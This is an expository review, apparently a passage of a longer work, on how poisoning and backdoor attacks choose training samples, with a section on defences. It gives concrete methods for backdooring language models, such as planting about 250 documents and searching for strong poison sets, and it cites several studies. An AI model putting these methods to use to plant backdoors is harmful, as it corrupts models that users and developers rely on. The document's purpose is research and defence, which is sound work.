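The k-center method tries to pick samples so that the largest distance from any sample to its nearest pick is as small as possible. With only 20 picks, it can use many of them on sparse regions, and it succeeded only about 51% of the time, far less than random selection. This seems to conflict with the brain-signal results, where isolated recordings beat random ones. One possible reason is that the attacks selected 5% of the recordings but only 0.04% of the photographs.

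### What the theory explains

*Diversity Matters* also offers a mathematical argument for coverage. It estimates the effect of poisoning a sample on a triggered input by looking at a single small training step. Let $\bar A_{\text{all}}$ be the average of this effect over all candidate samples, and $\bar A_S$ the average over a poison set $S$ of $B$ samples. Then

$$|\bar A_{\text{all}} - \bar A_S| \le L\sqrt{\Delta} + M\,\Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{s\in S}\left|w_s - \frac{1}{B}\right|$$

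$\Delta$ is the average squared distance from a candidate to the nearest chosen sample, $L$ limits how quickly the effect can change between neighbouring samples, and $M$ limits the effect of any chosen sample. $w_s$ is the share of candidates whose nearest chosen sample is $s$, and $\Gamma$ measures how unequal these shares are. For samples E, J and L in the twelve-point example, the shares are 8/12, 3/12 and 1/12 instead of a third each, and $\Gamma$ is 0.67.

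The bound implies that a set with small $\Delta$ and $\Gamma$ has nearly the same effect as the average candidate. But so does random selection, averaged over many draws. The theorem therefore explains why representative sets should be more reliable, but not directly why they should succeed more often. They could succeed more often if a random set tends to fail on inputs in regions it missed. Training also takes thousands of steps, during which the effects can change.

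### Poisoned samples that the network keeps forgetting

Samples that a network learns and then forgets during training tend to matter most for its class boundaries. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether the same is true of poisoned samples. In one run on CIFAR-10, the network never forgot 66% of the poisoned samples. Removing the least forgotten samples hardly lowered the attack's success rate until 40% of the poison set was gone, while removing random ones lowered it from the start.

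The method for finding useful samples starts with a random poison set, trains a network on it, discards the half that the network forgot least often, and refills the set at random. It repeats this ten times. When the attacker knew the victim's model and training settings, the final set needed 25% to 53% fewer samples than random selection to reach the same success rate on CIFAR-10, and 26% to 32% fewer on ten classes of ImageNet. When the attacker didn't know them, the reductions were 14% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 49% on the ImageNet classes.

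Xia and colleagues used a strong baseline, comparing the best of three chosen sets with the best of 30 random sets so that both methods had the same computing time. The savings look large partly because extra samples add little once an attack mostly works. In the tests with a known model, the success rate rose by only two to five percentage points.

They also checked whether the rule worked only because it chose images from the right classes. When the target was "truck", the chosen images came most often from "automobile". But random sets with the same mix of classes did no better than ordinary random sets. In *Diversity Matters*, matching the class mix seemed to add six points. The class mix may matter more in a set of 20 images than in one of a thousand or more, or the difference between the two results may be partly noise.

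In the *Diversity Matters* comparison, favouring often-forgotten samples averaged 87.6% over the six settings, against 83.4% for random selection and 96.3% for choosing the images nearest the cluster centres. It therefore helped, but less than favouring representative samples. However, the researchers who ran the comparison had also designed the winning rule, and a budget of 20 images limits how much ranking by forgetting can help.

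*Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attack* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2025) found that when the trigger is very faint, selective poisoning can work well on some classes and badly on others because it takes unequal numbers of samples from each. The paper's selection rule, also included in the comparison, combines influence scores with class balance and averaged 89.1%.

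In Xia and colleagues' method, a sample is "hard" if it is often forgotten after the trigger is added and the label changed. A clear picture of a truck is easy to classify as a truck but may be hard to learn as an aeroplane. Some of their often-forgotten samples could therefore be the same kind that Jiang and colleagues picked for low uncertainty. The large number of cars chosen for the target "truck" is evidence against this, since cars already resemble trucks.

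### Attacks that leave the labels correct

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class. Unrepresentative samples appear to work best in this setting.

*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who supplies the data for one class and sees nothing else. Under one selection rule, the attacker computes image features with a public network and picks the images with the largest average distance to their 50 nearest neighbours in the class. In one test with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 89.7% with hard images chosen this way, 56.2% with random images and 13.1% with easy ones. These are averages of only three runs, but the differences are very large.

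The gain depended on the data and the trigger. With 10% of the target class poisoned (1% of the CIFAR-10 training set), the rule raised the success rate from 45% to 92% for one trigger and from 38% to 53% for another. On photographs of traffic signs, it added only five to nine percentage points for the same network. Some variants that looked for hard images by training a model on unrelated photographs did worse than random selection on the traffic signs.

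Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, found a similar pattern in film reviews and online comments. They trained a model on the clean data, then poisoned the texts for which it gave the correct label the lowest probability. Across 48 combinations of dataset, model and attack, the average success rate was 67.7%, compared with 42.2% for random selection. Choosing texts whose correct label had a probability near 50% gave success rates of 53% to 55%. Random selection was best or tied for best in eight of these combinations.

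Some of that gap probably comes from failed training runs. In six of the combinations, random selection scored exactly zero and clean accuracy was either 50% or 86.0%. The 86.0% recurs in many other results for the same dataset, which suggests that those models gave every text the same label. Without these six combinations, the average advantage falls from 25.5 points to 19.5. For the simplest model, which had no such failed runs, the advantage was only about three points.

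The attack's success also depended on which model the attacker used to choose the samples. When Kirci and Gursoy chose film reviews with that simplest model, the attack succeeded 5% of the time against a large pretrained model, compared with about 90% when they used other pretrained models to choose them.

### Why the label affects which samples work best

The way a classifier learns offers an explanation. With the loss most classifiers use, a training step pushes up the score of a sample's label in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that label. Everything in the sample that can raise the score, including the trigger, receives part of this push.

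Suppose the target label is "car" and the network hasn't yet learned anything about the trigger. The probabilities below are invented.

| Sample with the trigger | Label in the poisoned data | Probability of "car", $p$ | Push, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car | Car, unchanged | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Unusual car | Car, unchanged | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Typical truck | Car, changed | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Unusual truck | Car, changed | 0.30 | 0.70 |

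If the label stays correct, the unusual car gives a push sixteen times as large as the typical one. The network can already recognise the typical car from its shape, so training on it does little to make the network use the trigger. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes the same mechanism in hard samples, where a network can avoid the difficult classification by learning to link the trigger with the target label.

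If the label changes, every sample gives a large push because its ordinary features contradict the new label. The typical truck gives a somewhat larger push than the unusual one, which fits Jiang and colleagues' success with samples that the model classified with high confidence. Because this difference is small, other properties of the poison set, such as its coverage, can determine how well the attack works.

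The candidate samples also differ. An attacker who changes labels can put the trigger on typical trucks, buses and ambulances, which resemble the inputs the attack is meant to affect. If the labels must stay correct, the attacker can use only cars. A typical car may be far from all of those inputs, but an unusual one may at least be closer to another class.

This explanation fits the published results, but none of these studies tested it by applying the same selection rules to the same data with and without changed labels. The studies also differ in their triggers, budgets and victim models. An experiment that held those fixed could show whether changing the labels alone reverses the ranking.

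### A near-constant number of documents

For language models, the number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 randomly placed documents worked on models of every size they trained, while 100 did not. They trained 72 models, including some with half or twice the usual amount of text for their size. They then continued training an existing model while varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again followed the number of poisoned samples. The same was true in fine-tuning, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

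Souly and colleagues didn't test any rule for selecting samples, but their result limits how many documents such a rule could save. If the number of documents an attack needs doesn't grow with the model, the number that better selection could save doesn't grow either. If the 25% to 53% reductions that Xia and colleagues found for photographs carried over to text, which nobody has shown, an attacker would need about 118 to 188 documents instead of 250. This would matter to someone who can place only 150 documents, but hardly at all to someone who can publish thousands.

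The result also counts somewhat against the idea that a poison set has to represent the data. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 250 documents can cover only a tiny part of such varied text. The response still carried over to other text, as one would expect if the model learned to react to the trigger itself, whatever the surrounding text. But the responses were simple and didn't depend on the text's subject. Souly and colleagues don't settle whether more complex behaviour would need more data, and coverage might matter more if the response had to vary with the subject.

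## Why strong single samples can make a weak poison set

Influence functions, forgetting counts and similar measures score each sample separately. An attacker who poisons the $k$ highest-scoring samples assumes that their effects add up, so that the $k$ strongest samples also form the strongest set. This assumption can fail even when every score is exactly right, because the effect of poisoning one sample depends on which others the attacker has poisoned.

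### Single effects and pair effects

*Pick Your Poison*, a study of backdoors in language models, splits the strength of a poison set $S$ into parts:

$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i\in S} a_i + \sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i<j}} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

Here $R(S)$ is the attack success rate after training, $c$ is the rate without poison, and $a_i$ is the effect of poisoning sample $i$ alone. The pair term $b_{ij}$ is the joint effect of samples $i$ and $j$ minus the sum of their single effects. The dots stand for interactions among three or more samples. Two samples are redundant if $b_{ij}$ is negative and complementary if positive. Ranking samples one by one uses only the $a_i$.

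Suppose an attacker can poison two of three photographs. X and Y are nearly identical pictures of a truck in daylight, and Z shows a bus at night. Poisoning X alone gives a success rate of 30%, Y alone 28% and Z alone 10%. These numbers and the pair terms below are invented.

| Pair | Sum of single effects | Pair term | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 58 | −25 | 33% |
| X and Z | 40 | +5 | 45% |
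| Y and Z | 38 | +2 | 40% |

X and Y are the two strongest samples individually, but they form the weakest pair. Once the attacker has poisoned X, adding Y gains only 3 points, while adding Z gains 15. Redundancy alone would cause this, because the pairs containing Z would still reach 40% and 38% without the two small bonuses.

In the ten-message spam filter from the start, the seven-link and eight-link messages are complementary because reversing only one label might not move the cut-off, but reversing both certainly will.

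*Pick Your Poison* proves that ranking samples by their individual effects can miss the best set by any margin, even if the attacker knows those effects exactly. Suppose three samples have an effect of 1 each and don't interact, while three others have an effect of 0.9 each and every pair of them adds 0.5. An attacker who picks the three top-ranked samples gets a total effect of 3, but the other three would give $2.7 + 1.5 = 4.2$. Increasing the pair bonus widens the gap without limit, though a real success rate can't go above 100%.

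An attacker can't simply measure all the interactions. A pool of 900 candidates contains 404,550 pairs, and testing each pair takes a training run.

### Adding a pair and removing it

Most research on group influence examines the effect of removing several samples from a training set. Interactions between removed samples can have the opposite sign from interactions between samples that an attacker adds.

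Suppose the model that predicts one delivery time for every parcel is trained on three parcels that took two days each, so it predicts two days. Adding a record of seven days raises the prediction to 3.25, and adding a second one raises it to 4. The two records are redundant, because together they add 2 days, less than twice the 1.25 days that the first adds alone. With all five records in the training set, removing one seven-day record lowers the prediction by only 0.75 days, because the other still keeps it high, but removing both lowers it by 2 days, more than twice as much.

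Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this second effect amplification. For linear regression, they prove that removing $m$ copies of a sample has

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{1-mh}$$

times the effect of removing one. The leverage $h$ measures how strongly a sample's own label pulls the model's prediction for that sample. In the parcel model, each of the five records has a leverage of 1/5, which gives a factor of 2.67, the same as 2 divided by 0.75.

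The opposite effect is cancellation, in which removing two samples changes the prediction less than removing only one of them. Hu and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, both effects can make a ranking by individual effect miss the most influential set, even when those effects are calculated exactly. Recalculating the scores after each pick captures only some of the interactions and takes more computation.

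Adding up the influences of single samples can still work well for some purposes. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) formed 1,700 groups of training samples in each of five datasets, then removed each group in turn and retrained a logistic regression model. The summed influences put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the effect of removing a group. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, which probably made them easier to rank than poison sets of equal size. Koh and colleagues also constructed examples in which the summed influences don't match the actual effects.

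The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) described research on group influence as limited. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), Heo, Yun and colleagues tested groups of closely similar samples. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the correlation between the samples' summed influence and the group's actual effect ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding a term for interactions between pairs of samples raised the correlation by up to 0.67.

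For logistic regression with two classes, their pair term is

$$\kappa(a,b) = (p_a - y_a)(p_b - y_b)\,\langle x_a, x_b\rangle_M$$

where $y$ is the label (0 or 1), $p$ is the model's predicted probability of label 1, and the last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, taking the curvature of the loss into account. A positive value reduces the benefit of adding both samples. If two similar inputs have the same label, the model's errors on them have the same sign, so the term is positive and the samples are redundant. If their labels differ, the samples are complementary. In an ordinary backdoor attack, every poisoned sample has the same target label, so the formula suggests that similar poisoned samples are redundant.

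Heo and colleagues also used influence to choose helpful training data for a language model with 8 billion parameters. They selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. Ranking examples by single influence gave an average score of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from random selection, while including the pair term gave 66.9. On school mathematics problems, ranking by single influence scored 19, compared with 47 for random selection. In their smaller tests on images, the top-ranked subsets came from only a few classes, which may explain the poor results.

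Such gaps can matter in a poison set even though the victim also trains on clean data, because the model learns the backdoor only from the poisoned samples.

### Similar samples and a little randomness

The same problem arose in an attack on photographs that used a different score. In *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) wanted to choose images without first training a model on poisoned data. They computed each image's feature vector with and without the trigger and measured how similar the two vectors were. If the vectors are nearly the same but the two versions of the image have different labels, the network has to learn from a small difference. They therefore expected such images to be especially useful to an attacker.

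Each attack poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The 500 images with the highest similarity scores worked better than the 500 with the lowest, but both sets did worse than 500 random images. Drawing 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar images worked better than drawing them at random from the whole dataset. The similarity score was useful for excluding weak samples but not for choosing among the rest.

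This mixed rule beat random selection in all 72 combinations of trigger, network and image processing in the main CIFAR-10 test, with an average gain of 4.4 to 8.0 percentage points depending on the trigger. As the researchers enlarged the pool from which they drew samples, the success rate first rose and then fell. A fall is expected because drawing from the whole dataset is the same as random selection.

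Li, Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of the top 500 to a lack of diversity, based on a two-dimensional plot in which those images cover little of the dataset. The highest-scoring images could also be weak individually, as well as redundant, because if adding the trigger hardly changes an image's features, the network may learn little about the trigger from it. Comparing a tightly clustered set with a spread-out one at the same average similarity would help separate the two explanations. The study also gives a mathematical argument for combining similarity with diversity, but it assumes as many poisoned samples as clean ones, whereas the poisoning rate in the main experiments is 1%.

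### The same budget, very different results

*Pick Your Poison* measured the strength of whole poison sets by fine-tuning a language model on each. The 3% to 80% range mentioned earlier came from three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model. For each backdoor, every test used the same clean data and the same number of poisoned samples.

Strong poison sets were rare in one small benchmark, where each set had four samples from a pool of 900. Random sets had an average success rate of 4%, and 82% of them failed on every test input. The best of 1,500 random sets reached 39%.

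The researchers also tested every candidate alone. The four that did best alone reached 49% together, so knowing the individual effects helped a lot. But four copies of the best one scored 0%, perhaps because the model learned to react to that text instead of the trigger. A greedy search that tried every possible addition scored 0% with two samples, 33% with three and 76% with four.

The jump from 0% to 76% could happen even if ranking samples by their individual strength works. If each sample added a fixed amount of hidden strength, and the backdoor worked only above some threshold, the success rates of single samples wouldn't sum to that of the set, but the samples that were strongest alone would still form the best set. A threshold alone can't explain the gap between 49% and 76%, so that gap is better evidence that samples interact.

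Estimating influence instead of measuring it adds another source of error. The rank correlation between one widely used influence score and the measured effect of single samples was 0.52, 0.23 and −0.17 for the three backdoors. With more candidates, the top scores are more likely to be overestimates. When the pool for a smaller model was enlarged from 900 to 50,000 candidates, the influence scores of the selected sets rose, but their actual success rate fell from 36% to 16%. Interactions between samples alone can't explain this drop, since the scores for single samples were also unreliable.

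Penalising similarity between the chosen samples often helped. In a larger version of the benchmark, sets chosen purely by influence succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, while the best combination of influence and diversity reached 76%. Because many combinations were tried, the 76% probably overstates how well the method works. Choosing only for diversity did worse than choosing only by influence.

A diverse set doesn't have to represent the data, since it can consist entirely of outliers. The study came closest to testing representativeness with a score for a candidate's average similarity to a set of held-out inputs, which resembles local density. The best set chosen with this score reached 37% on one backdoor, where random sets averaged 28%. On the other two backdoors, the score wasn't among the ten best.

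The study's own method trains a small language model on already tested examples to predict the strength of a whole poison set. It then scores many untested sets, tests the most promising ones and keeps the best. The table gives success rates in percent on the small benchmarks. Every method except the random average had 1,500 training runs.

| Method | Backdoor 1 | Backdoor 2 | Backdoor 3 | Average |
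|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, average | 4 | 39 | 28 | 24 |
| Random sets, best of 1,500 | 39 | 76 | 52 | 56 |
| Best of the 1,500 sets with the highest influence scores | 58 | 68 | 41 | 56 |
| Learned set search | 72 | 92 | 67 | 77 |

Ranking by influence did no better on average than testing random sets and keeping the best, given equal numbers of tries. The learned search did better on all three backdoors, though its figures are for the best version tried on each backdoor, which favours it slightly. Another version reached 67% on backdoor 1.

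### How far the results carry over

The experiments used conditions in which the choice of samples was likely to matter most. The small benchmarks had only 100 or 200 clean samples, the larger versions had about 1,000, and the researchers used the smallest poison budget at which attacks began to work. With a larger budget, a random set would be less likely to fail completely, and the advantage of choosing samples deliberately might shrink, as it did for brain signals.

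A search on one small benchmark took 1,500 training runs and about 76 hours on a single graphics processor. The predictor could be reused for longer training on more clean data, where it needed only about ten of these longer runs. The sets it found averaged 69%, compared with 52% for the best of 120 random sets, which took about the same computing time.

The chosen sets transferred only partly to other models. The researchers tested ten sets chosen for the original model and ten random sets on nine other models. The best chosen set beat the best random set on six models for each of two backdoors and on four for the third. That is 16 of 27 comparisons, little more than the 13 or 14 expected by chance, and some of the differences were tiny. On average over the nine models, however, many of the chosen sets did better than random ones for two of the backdoors.

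The results also depended on how the victim model was trained. The main experiments used full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set, so that the same poison set always gives the same result. This rules out lucky training runs as the reason some sets won, but most real training uses small batches in random order. With small random batches, the learned search still beat influence ranking on average, although results varied widely between seeds. This test didn't include random sets, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage over random selection remained.

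Doubling the clean data while keeping the poison sets the same reduced every attack to 0% with full-batch training. With small batches, some runs still reached as much as 71%, so the 0% result doesn't show that twice as much clean data would stop such an attack in practice.

### What testing only random sets can miss

The average damage from a few random poison sets estimates what to expect from an attacker who can't choose which samples to poison. An attacker who relies on an expired domain or a handful of protest posts may have little more choice. The average is not an upper bound on the damage from an attacker who has a copy of the data and time for trial runs.

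In another experiment, *Pick Your Poison* tested 750 random pairs of poisoned samples for planting a backdoor in a shopping agent, a language model that buys products in a simulated online store. The average success rate was 8.5% and the median was zero, but the top 5% of pairs succeeded at least 66% of the time and the best reached 84%. An evaluator who tested one pair would probably conclude that the attack doesn't work. Even with ten random pairs, the chance of missing every pair in the top 5% is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

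Evaluators could therefore report the spread and the highest results along with the average, and state how many trial runs they allowed the attacker. *Pick Your Poison* argues that claims about vulnerability mean little without the number of trial runs. This number matters most in tests of defences, because a defence that stops typical random sets could still fail against the strongest ones. The researchers didn't test their strongest sets against such defences, so it is unknown how much less effective the defences would be.

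## What defenders can do with the same sampling methods

Defenders, like attackers, have limited resources and cannot examine every sample in a large training set, so they have to decide which samples to check, keep or discard. Rules that help an attacker choose samples can also help with these decisions.

### Checking a random sample by hand

The simplest defence is to draw training samples at random and look at them. If a share $r$ of the data is poisoned, one check misses the poison with probability $1-r$. The probability that $m$ independent checks find at least one poisoned sample is

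$$1-(1-r)^m$$

If 0.5% of the data is poisoned, checking 600 randomly chosen samples finds at least one poisoned sample about 95% of the time. In general, if a fraction $r$ of the data is poisoned, a 95% chance of finding a poisoned sample takes about $3/r$ checks. If 600 checks find nothing, the poisoned share is probably below 0.5%, but it may not be zero.

A defender who checks samples at random has the same chance of finding poison however the attacker chose it, so a poison set made of cluster centres is as likely to turn up as a random one of the same size. Very small shares are hard to find either way. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training text. If they made up the same share of its documents, a defender would need to check nearly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one.

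The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises a poisoned sample on sight. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested this with 48 professional annotators. Each checked 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned using one of 16 attacks. The annotators caught about 92% of the poisoned images when only the labels were wrong, 89% when the attacker had changed both image and label, and fewer than 14% when the attacker had altered the image but left the label correct. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images.

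If an inspector recognises only a share $q$ of poisoned samples, $r$ in the formula becomes $rq$. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, an inspector who checks 600 samples then has a 94% chance of finding a wrong label, but at most a 34% chance of finding an altered image with a correct label. The inspector would also raise about 55 false alarms, so even a correct detection would be hard to use. People may do better with images larger than CIFAR-10's, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test these.

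Many automated defences need a reference set of clean samples, but random draws don't reliably provide one. If 0.5% of the data is poisoned, 39% of random sets of 100 contain at least one poisoned sample. When Zeng and colleagues put a single poisoned image into a reference set of 100, one detector went from catching 99.95% of poisoned samples to catching 3.11%.

### Dividing the checks among groups

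Stratified sampling, which checks each class separately, helps when the poison is concentrated in a small class. Suppose 300 of 10,000 photographs are labeled "ambulance" and an attacker has altered 50 of those 300. For a 95% chance of finding at least one altered photograph, a defender needs to check about 600 chosen at random from the whole dataset, but only 17 chosen at random from the ambulance class.

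A defender who doesn't know which class is under attack can divide the checks equally among the classes. With ten classes, 600 checks allow 60 per class, enough to almost certainly reveal the altered ambulance photographs. Equal division protects large classes less well. If the 50 altered photographs were among 3,000 labelled "car", 60 checks of that class would have only a 64% chance of finding at least one.

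Grouping samples by label doesn't work well when the labels are wrong. The 48 trucks that Dahme relabelled would be among about 5,700 training recordings labelled "car", and a defender would need about 355 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the defender could group the recordings by sound and all the trucks fell into one group, about a quarter of that group would have the wrong label, and ten checks would be enough. Defenders therefore have a reason to cluster samples in feature space before deciding which to inspect. They could similarly use vulnerability predictors to decide which test inputs to watch.

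### Labels that disagree with their neighbours

A computer can check every label by comparing it with the labels of similar samples. Paudice and colleagues proposed a method that corrects suspicious labels instead of deleting the samples:

1. For each training sample, find a fixed number of nearest neighbours.
2. Find the most common label among them.
3. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold of at least one half, give it to the sample. Otherwise, leave the sample's label alone.

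They tested the method on their own greedy attack, which flipped 20 of 100 training labels. On breast cancer and spam data, a linear classifier trained after relabelling performed about as well as one trained on clean data, and on handwritten digits it performed very slightly worse. When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels. The defender also needed a small trusted dataset to choose the number of neighbours.

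The defence is most likely to change correct labels where classes meet. On the earlier number line, the lower class runs from −2 to 2 and the upper class from 4 to 8. Suppose the attacker flips the label of sample 0 and the defender checks each label against the sample's three nearest neighbours. Relabelling by simple majority corrects sample 0 but wrongly changes sample 2, because two of its nearest neighbours, 0 and 4, now carry the upper label. Requiring all three neighbours to agree corrects sample 0 and leaves sample 2 alone. However, Paudice and colleagues found that requiring more agreement weakened the defence against their attack.

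The tests covered only chosen flips. Random flips should be easier to correct than concentrated ones because they are scattered. In the earlier cluster of 40 night-time photographs, 21 had wrong labels. If each photograph's label were decided by a vote among the other 39, the wrong label would win every time, so the defence would keep the 21 wrong labels and change the 19 correct ones to match.

### Auditing labels by retraining

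Dey and Islam (2026) found in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* that neighbour checks depend heavily on the feature space. They studied a backdoor attack that uses an optimised ranking to choose 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and changes only their labels.

Against an attack that makes a network label dogs as cats, the same neighbour check worked much better with features from networks that had not been trained on the poisoned labels. The AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned sample looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was only 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. It rose to 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network that had never seen the dataset's labels, and to 0.995 with features from the victim's type of network trained on clean labels. Training on wrong labels apparently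 moves the features of mislabelled images towards those of their false class, where their neighbours' labels match theirs.

Dey and Islam then deleted the most suspicious images and retrained the victim. The table compares three checks that used DINOv2 features. Each check deleted 2,728 images for the dog attack and 2,981 for an attack that makes the network label trucks as deer.

| Check | AUROC, dog attack | Attack success afterwards, dog attack | Attack success afterwards, truck attack |
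|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| Disagreement with neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6% | 8.6% |
| Closer to another class's centre | 0.951 | 25.7% | 0.2% |
| Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors | 0.959 | 67.3% | 51.3% |

In the dog attack, deleting the images ranked highest by the check with the lowest AUROC produced the safest model. AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but a defender deletes only the images at the top. Choosing a check by its AUROC could therefore leave a defender with a worse model, so Dey and Islam recommend judging checks by retraining the model after the deletions.

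The class-centre check kept accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean labels. For the truck attack, it deleted 6% of the images and raised accuracy from 89.5% to 92.2%, compared with 92.6% for the clean-label model. SPECTRE, an older defence that searches the poisoned model's own features, also nearly eliminated the attack, but it deleted 20% of the images and reached only 90.9% accuracy.

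The check works less well when the two classes look alike. No truck image labelled "deer" would share its label with most of its neighbours, but 265 dog images labelled "cat" would. For the dog and cat pair and two others with such images, the retrained network still misclassified about a quarter of triggered inputs.

All the flips in this study were chosen, so it shows that a defence can work against chosen flips but not whether random ones are easier to remove. The class-centre check was the best in the study but also the most fragile. When the attacker took it into account, the check found only 1.4% of the flips in the dog attack, while the neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips. In a further test, switching to the neighbour check did not clearly make the retrained model safer.

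### Keeping representative samples

A defender can keep the samples that best represent each class instead of looking for poison. Zeng and colleagues tested a simple version that picks the 100 images in each class whose pixel values are closest to the class average. Against a label-flipping attack, 92% of the images picked from the affected class were clean, compared with 83% for random picks. Against a standard backdoor, the method did slightly worse than random selection, with 63% of its picks clean compared with 67%. They also tried picking the images closest to class centres reconstructed from the poisoned model. For one backdoor that leaves labels correct, all 100 images this method picked from the target class were poisoned.

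Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looked for representative samples in gradient space, where two samples are close if they would change the model in similar ways. Their defence, EPIC, runs during training:

1. Train the network normally for the first 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Compute a loss gradient for every sample, using only the input to the last layer to save time.
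3. Pick medoids within each class by greedy facility location, until they make up 10% to 30% of the data.
4. Assign every sample to its nearest medoid, and drop each medoid that represents only itself.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

The defence is meant for clean-label attacks, especially those on a single input. Yang and colleagues found that the poisoned images that make these attacks work soon become isolated, with gradients unlike those of their class and of each other. In one attack on a network trained from scratch, only 8% of the 500 poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success.

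When medoids made up 10% of the data, the success rate of the gradient-matching attack fell from 45% to about 2%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. At 30%, the success rate was below 1%, but accuracy was only 87.1%. Training took 88 to 110 minutes, compared with 78 without the defence.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) later tested EPIC against gradient matching in *SAGE*. EPIC removed about 40% of the training set, mostly clean images, but only about 58 of the 500 poisoned ones. Even so, the attack succeeded in only 5% to 10% of trials, which fits the finding that most poisoned images contribute little.

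Dropping isolated samples could also cause errors on the rare inputs that depend on them, as Feldman and Zhang's removal of memorised images did.

Yang and colleagues tested attacks that alter randomly selected images. They left cases where the attacker chooses the starting images to future work, so their results are evidence only about random selection.

### Keeping the samples a model is unsure about

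*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) found that choosing samples to cover every region of the data can bring in poison, because the poisoned regions are covered too. Its method instead keeps samples the model remains uncertain about, because networks usually learn backdoor samples quickly and become confident about them, while many clean samples stay difficult.

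They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

A two-class prediction of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06, while one of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67. After ten warm-up epochs, the defence averages each sample's entropy over the next 40. During those 40 epochs, it also trains the model to be less confident about samples that are already uncertain, which widens the gap between clean and poisoned samples. It then trains a new network on the most uncertain samples, about 55% of the dataset.

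Zhao and Wressnegger tested the defence against eight backdoors on CIFAR-10, most with 5% of the data poisoned. Each backdoor succeeded at least 95% of the time without a defence, and the defence cut the average success rate to 1.8% and the highest to 5.7%. The best earlier defence in the comparison allowed an average success rate of 15.3%. Average accuracy was 94.4% with or without the defence, and the whole process took about as long as ordinary training.

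In the worst case, about 150 of 2,500 poisoned images remained in the selected data. That was too few to keep this backdoor working, but *Diversity Matters* planted a different one with only 20 well-chosen images. The main tests used each attack's standard settings and didn't compare chosen with random images, so they don't show whether the defence works equally well against both.

### Cleaning from 22 verified examples

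Han and colleagues assume that an expert has already identified a few clean and poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10, their method, SAGE, uses two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. It compares every other training image with these 22, using a feature extractor trained on a separate dataset. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is a weighted average:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

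Here $g_j$ is 1 if verified image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ controls how much more the closest matches count. The defender deletes image $i$ if the result is at least 0.5. Training the extractor took about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

Against three clean-label attacks on single inputs, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average. It deleted at most 2% of the training set, and no attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

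SAGE wrongly deleted about 200 clean images when its clean examples included the same number from every class, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when the examples were drawn at random regardless of class. Twenty random draws from ten equal classes miss 1.2 classes on average, which leaves SAGE with no clean examples from those classes for comparison.

Han and colleagues also tested SAGE on three versions of *Wicked Oddities*, the clean-label attack that uses chosen images. SAGE reduced the attacks' success rate on triggered inputs from 90–94% to 27–46%, while accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. They didn't run the same attacks with random images, so it is unclear whether chosen images are harder to find.

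The method also depends on someone finding the first two poisoned images, which the annotators' results suggest is difficult when the labels are correct.

### Proving that a prediction can't change

A certificate is a proof that no choice of $k$ altered labels can change a particular prediction. The usual method divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. The rule that assigns samples to parts must not depend on their labels, so that one altered label affects only one part and at most one vote.

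Suppose nine models vote on a photograph, seven for "car" and two for "truck". If an attacker changes two votes, "car" still wins by five to four. Changing a third vote gives "truck" the majority. The prediction is therefore certain to survive any two altered labels. In general, if the winning class has $n_1$ votes and its closest rival has $n_2$, the guarantee covers

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

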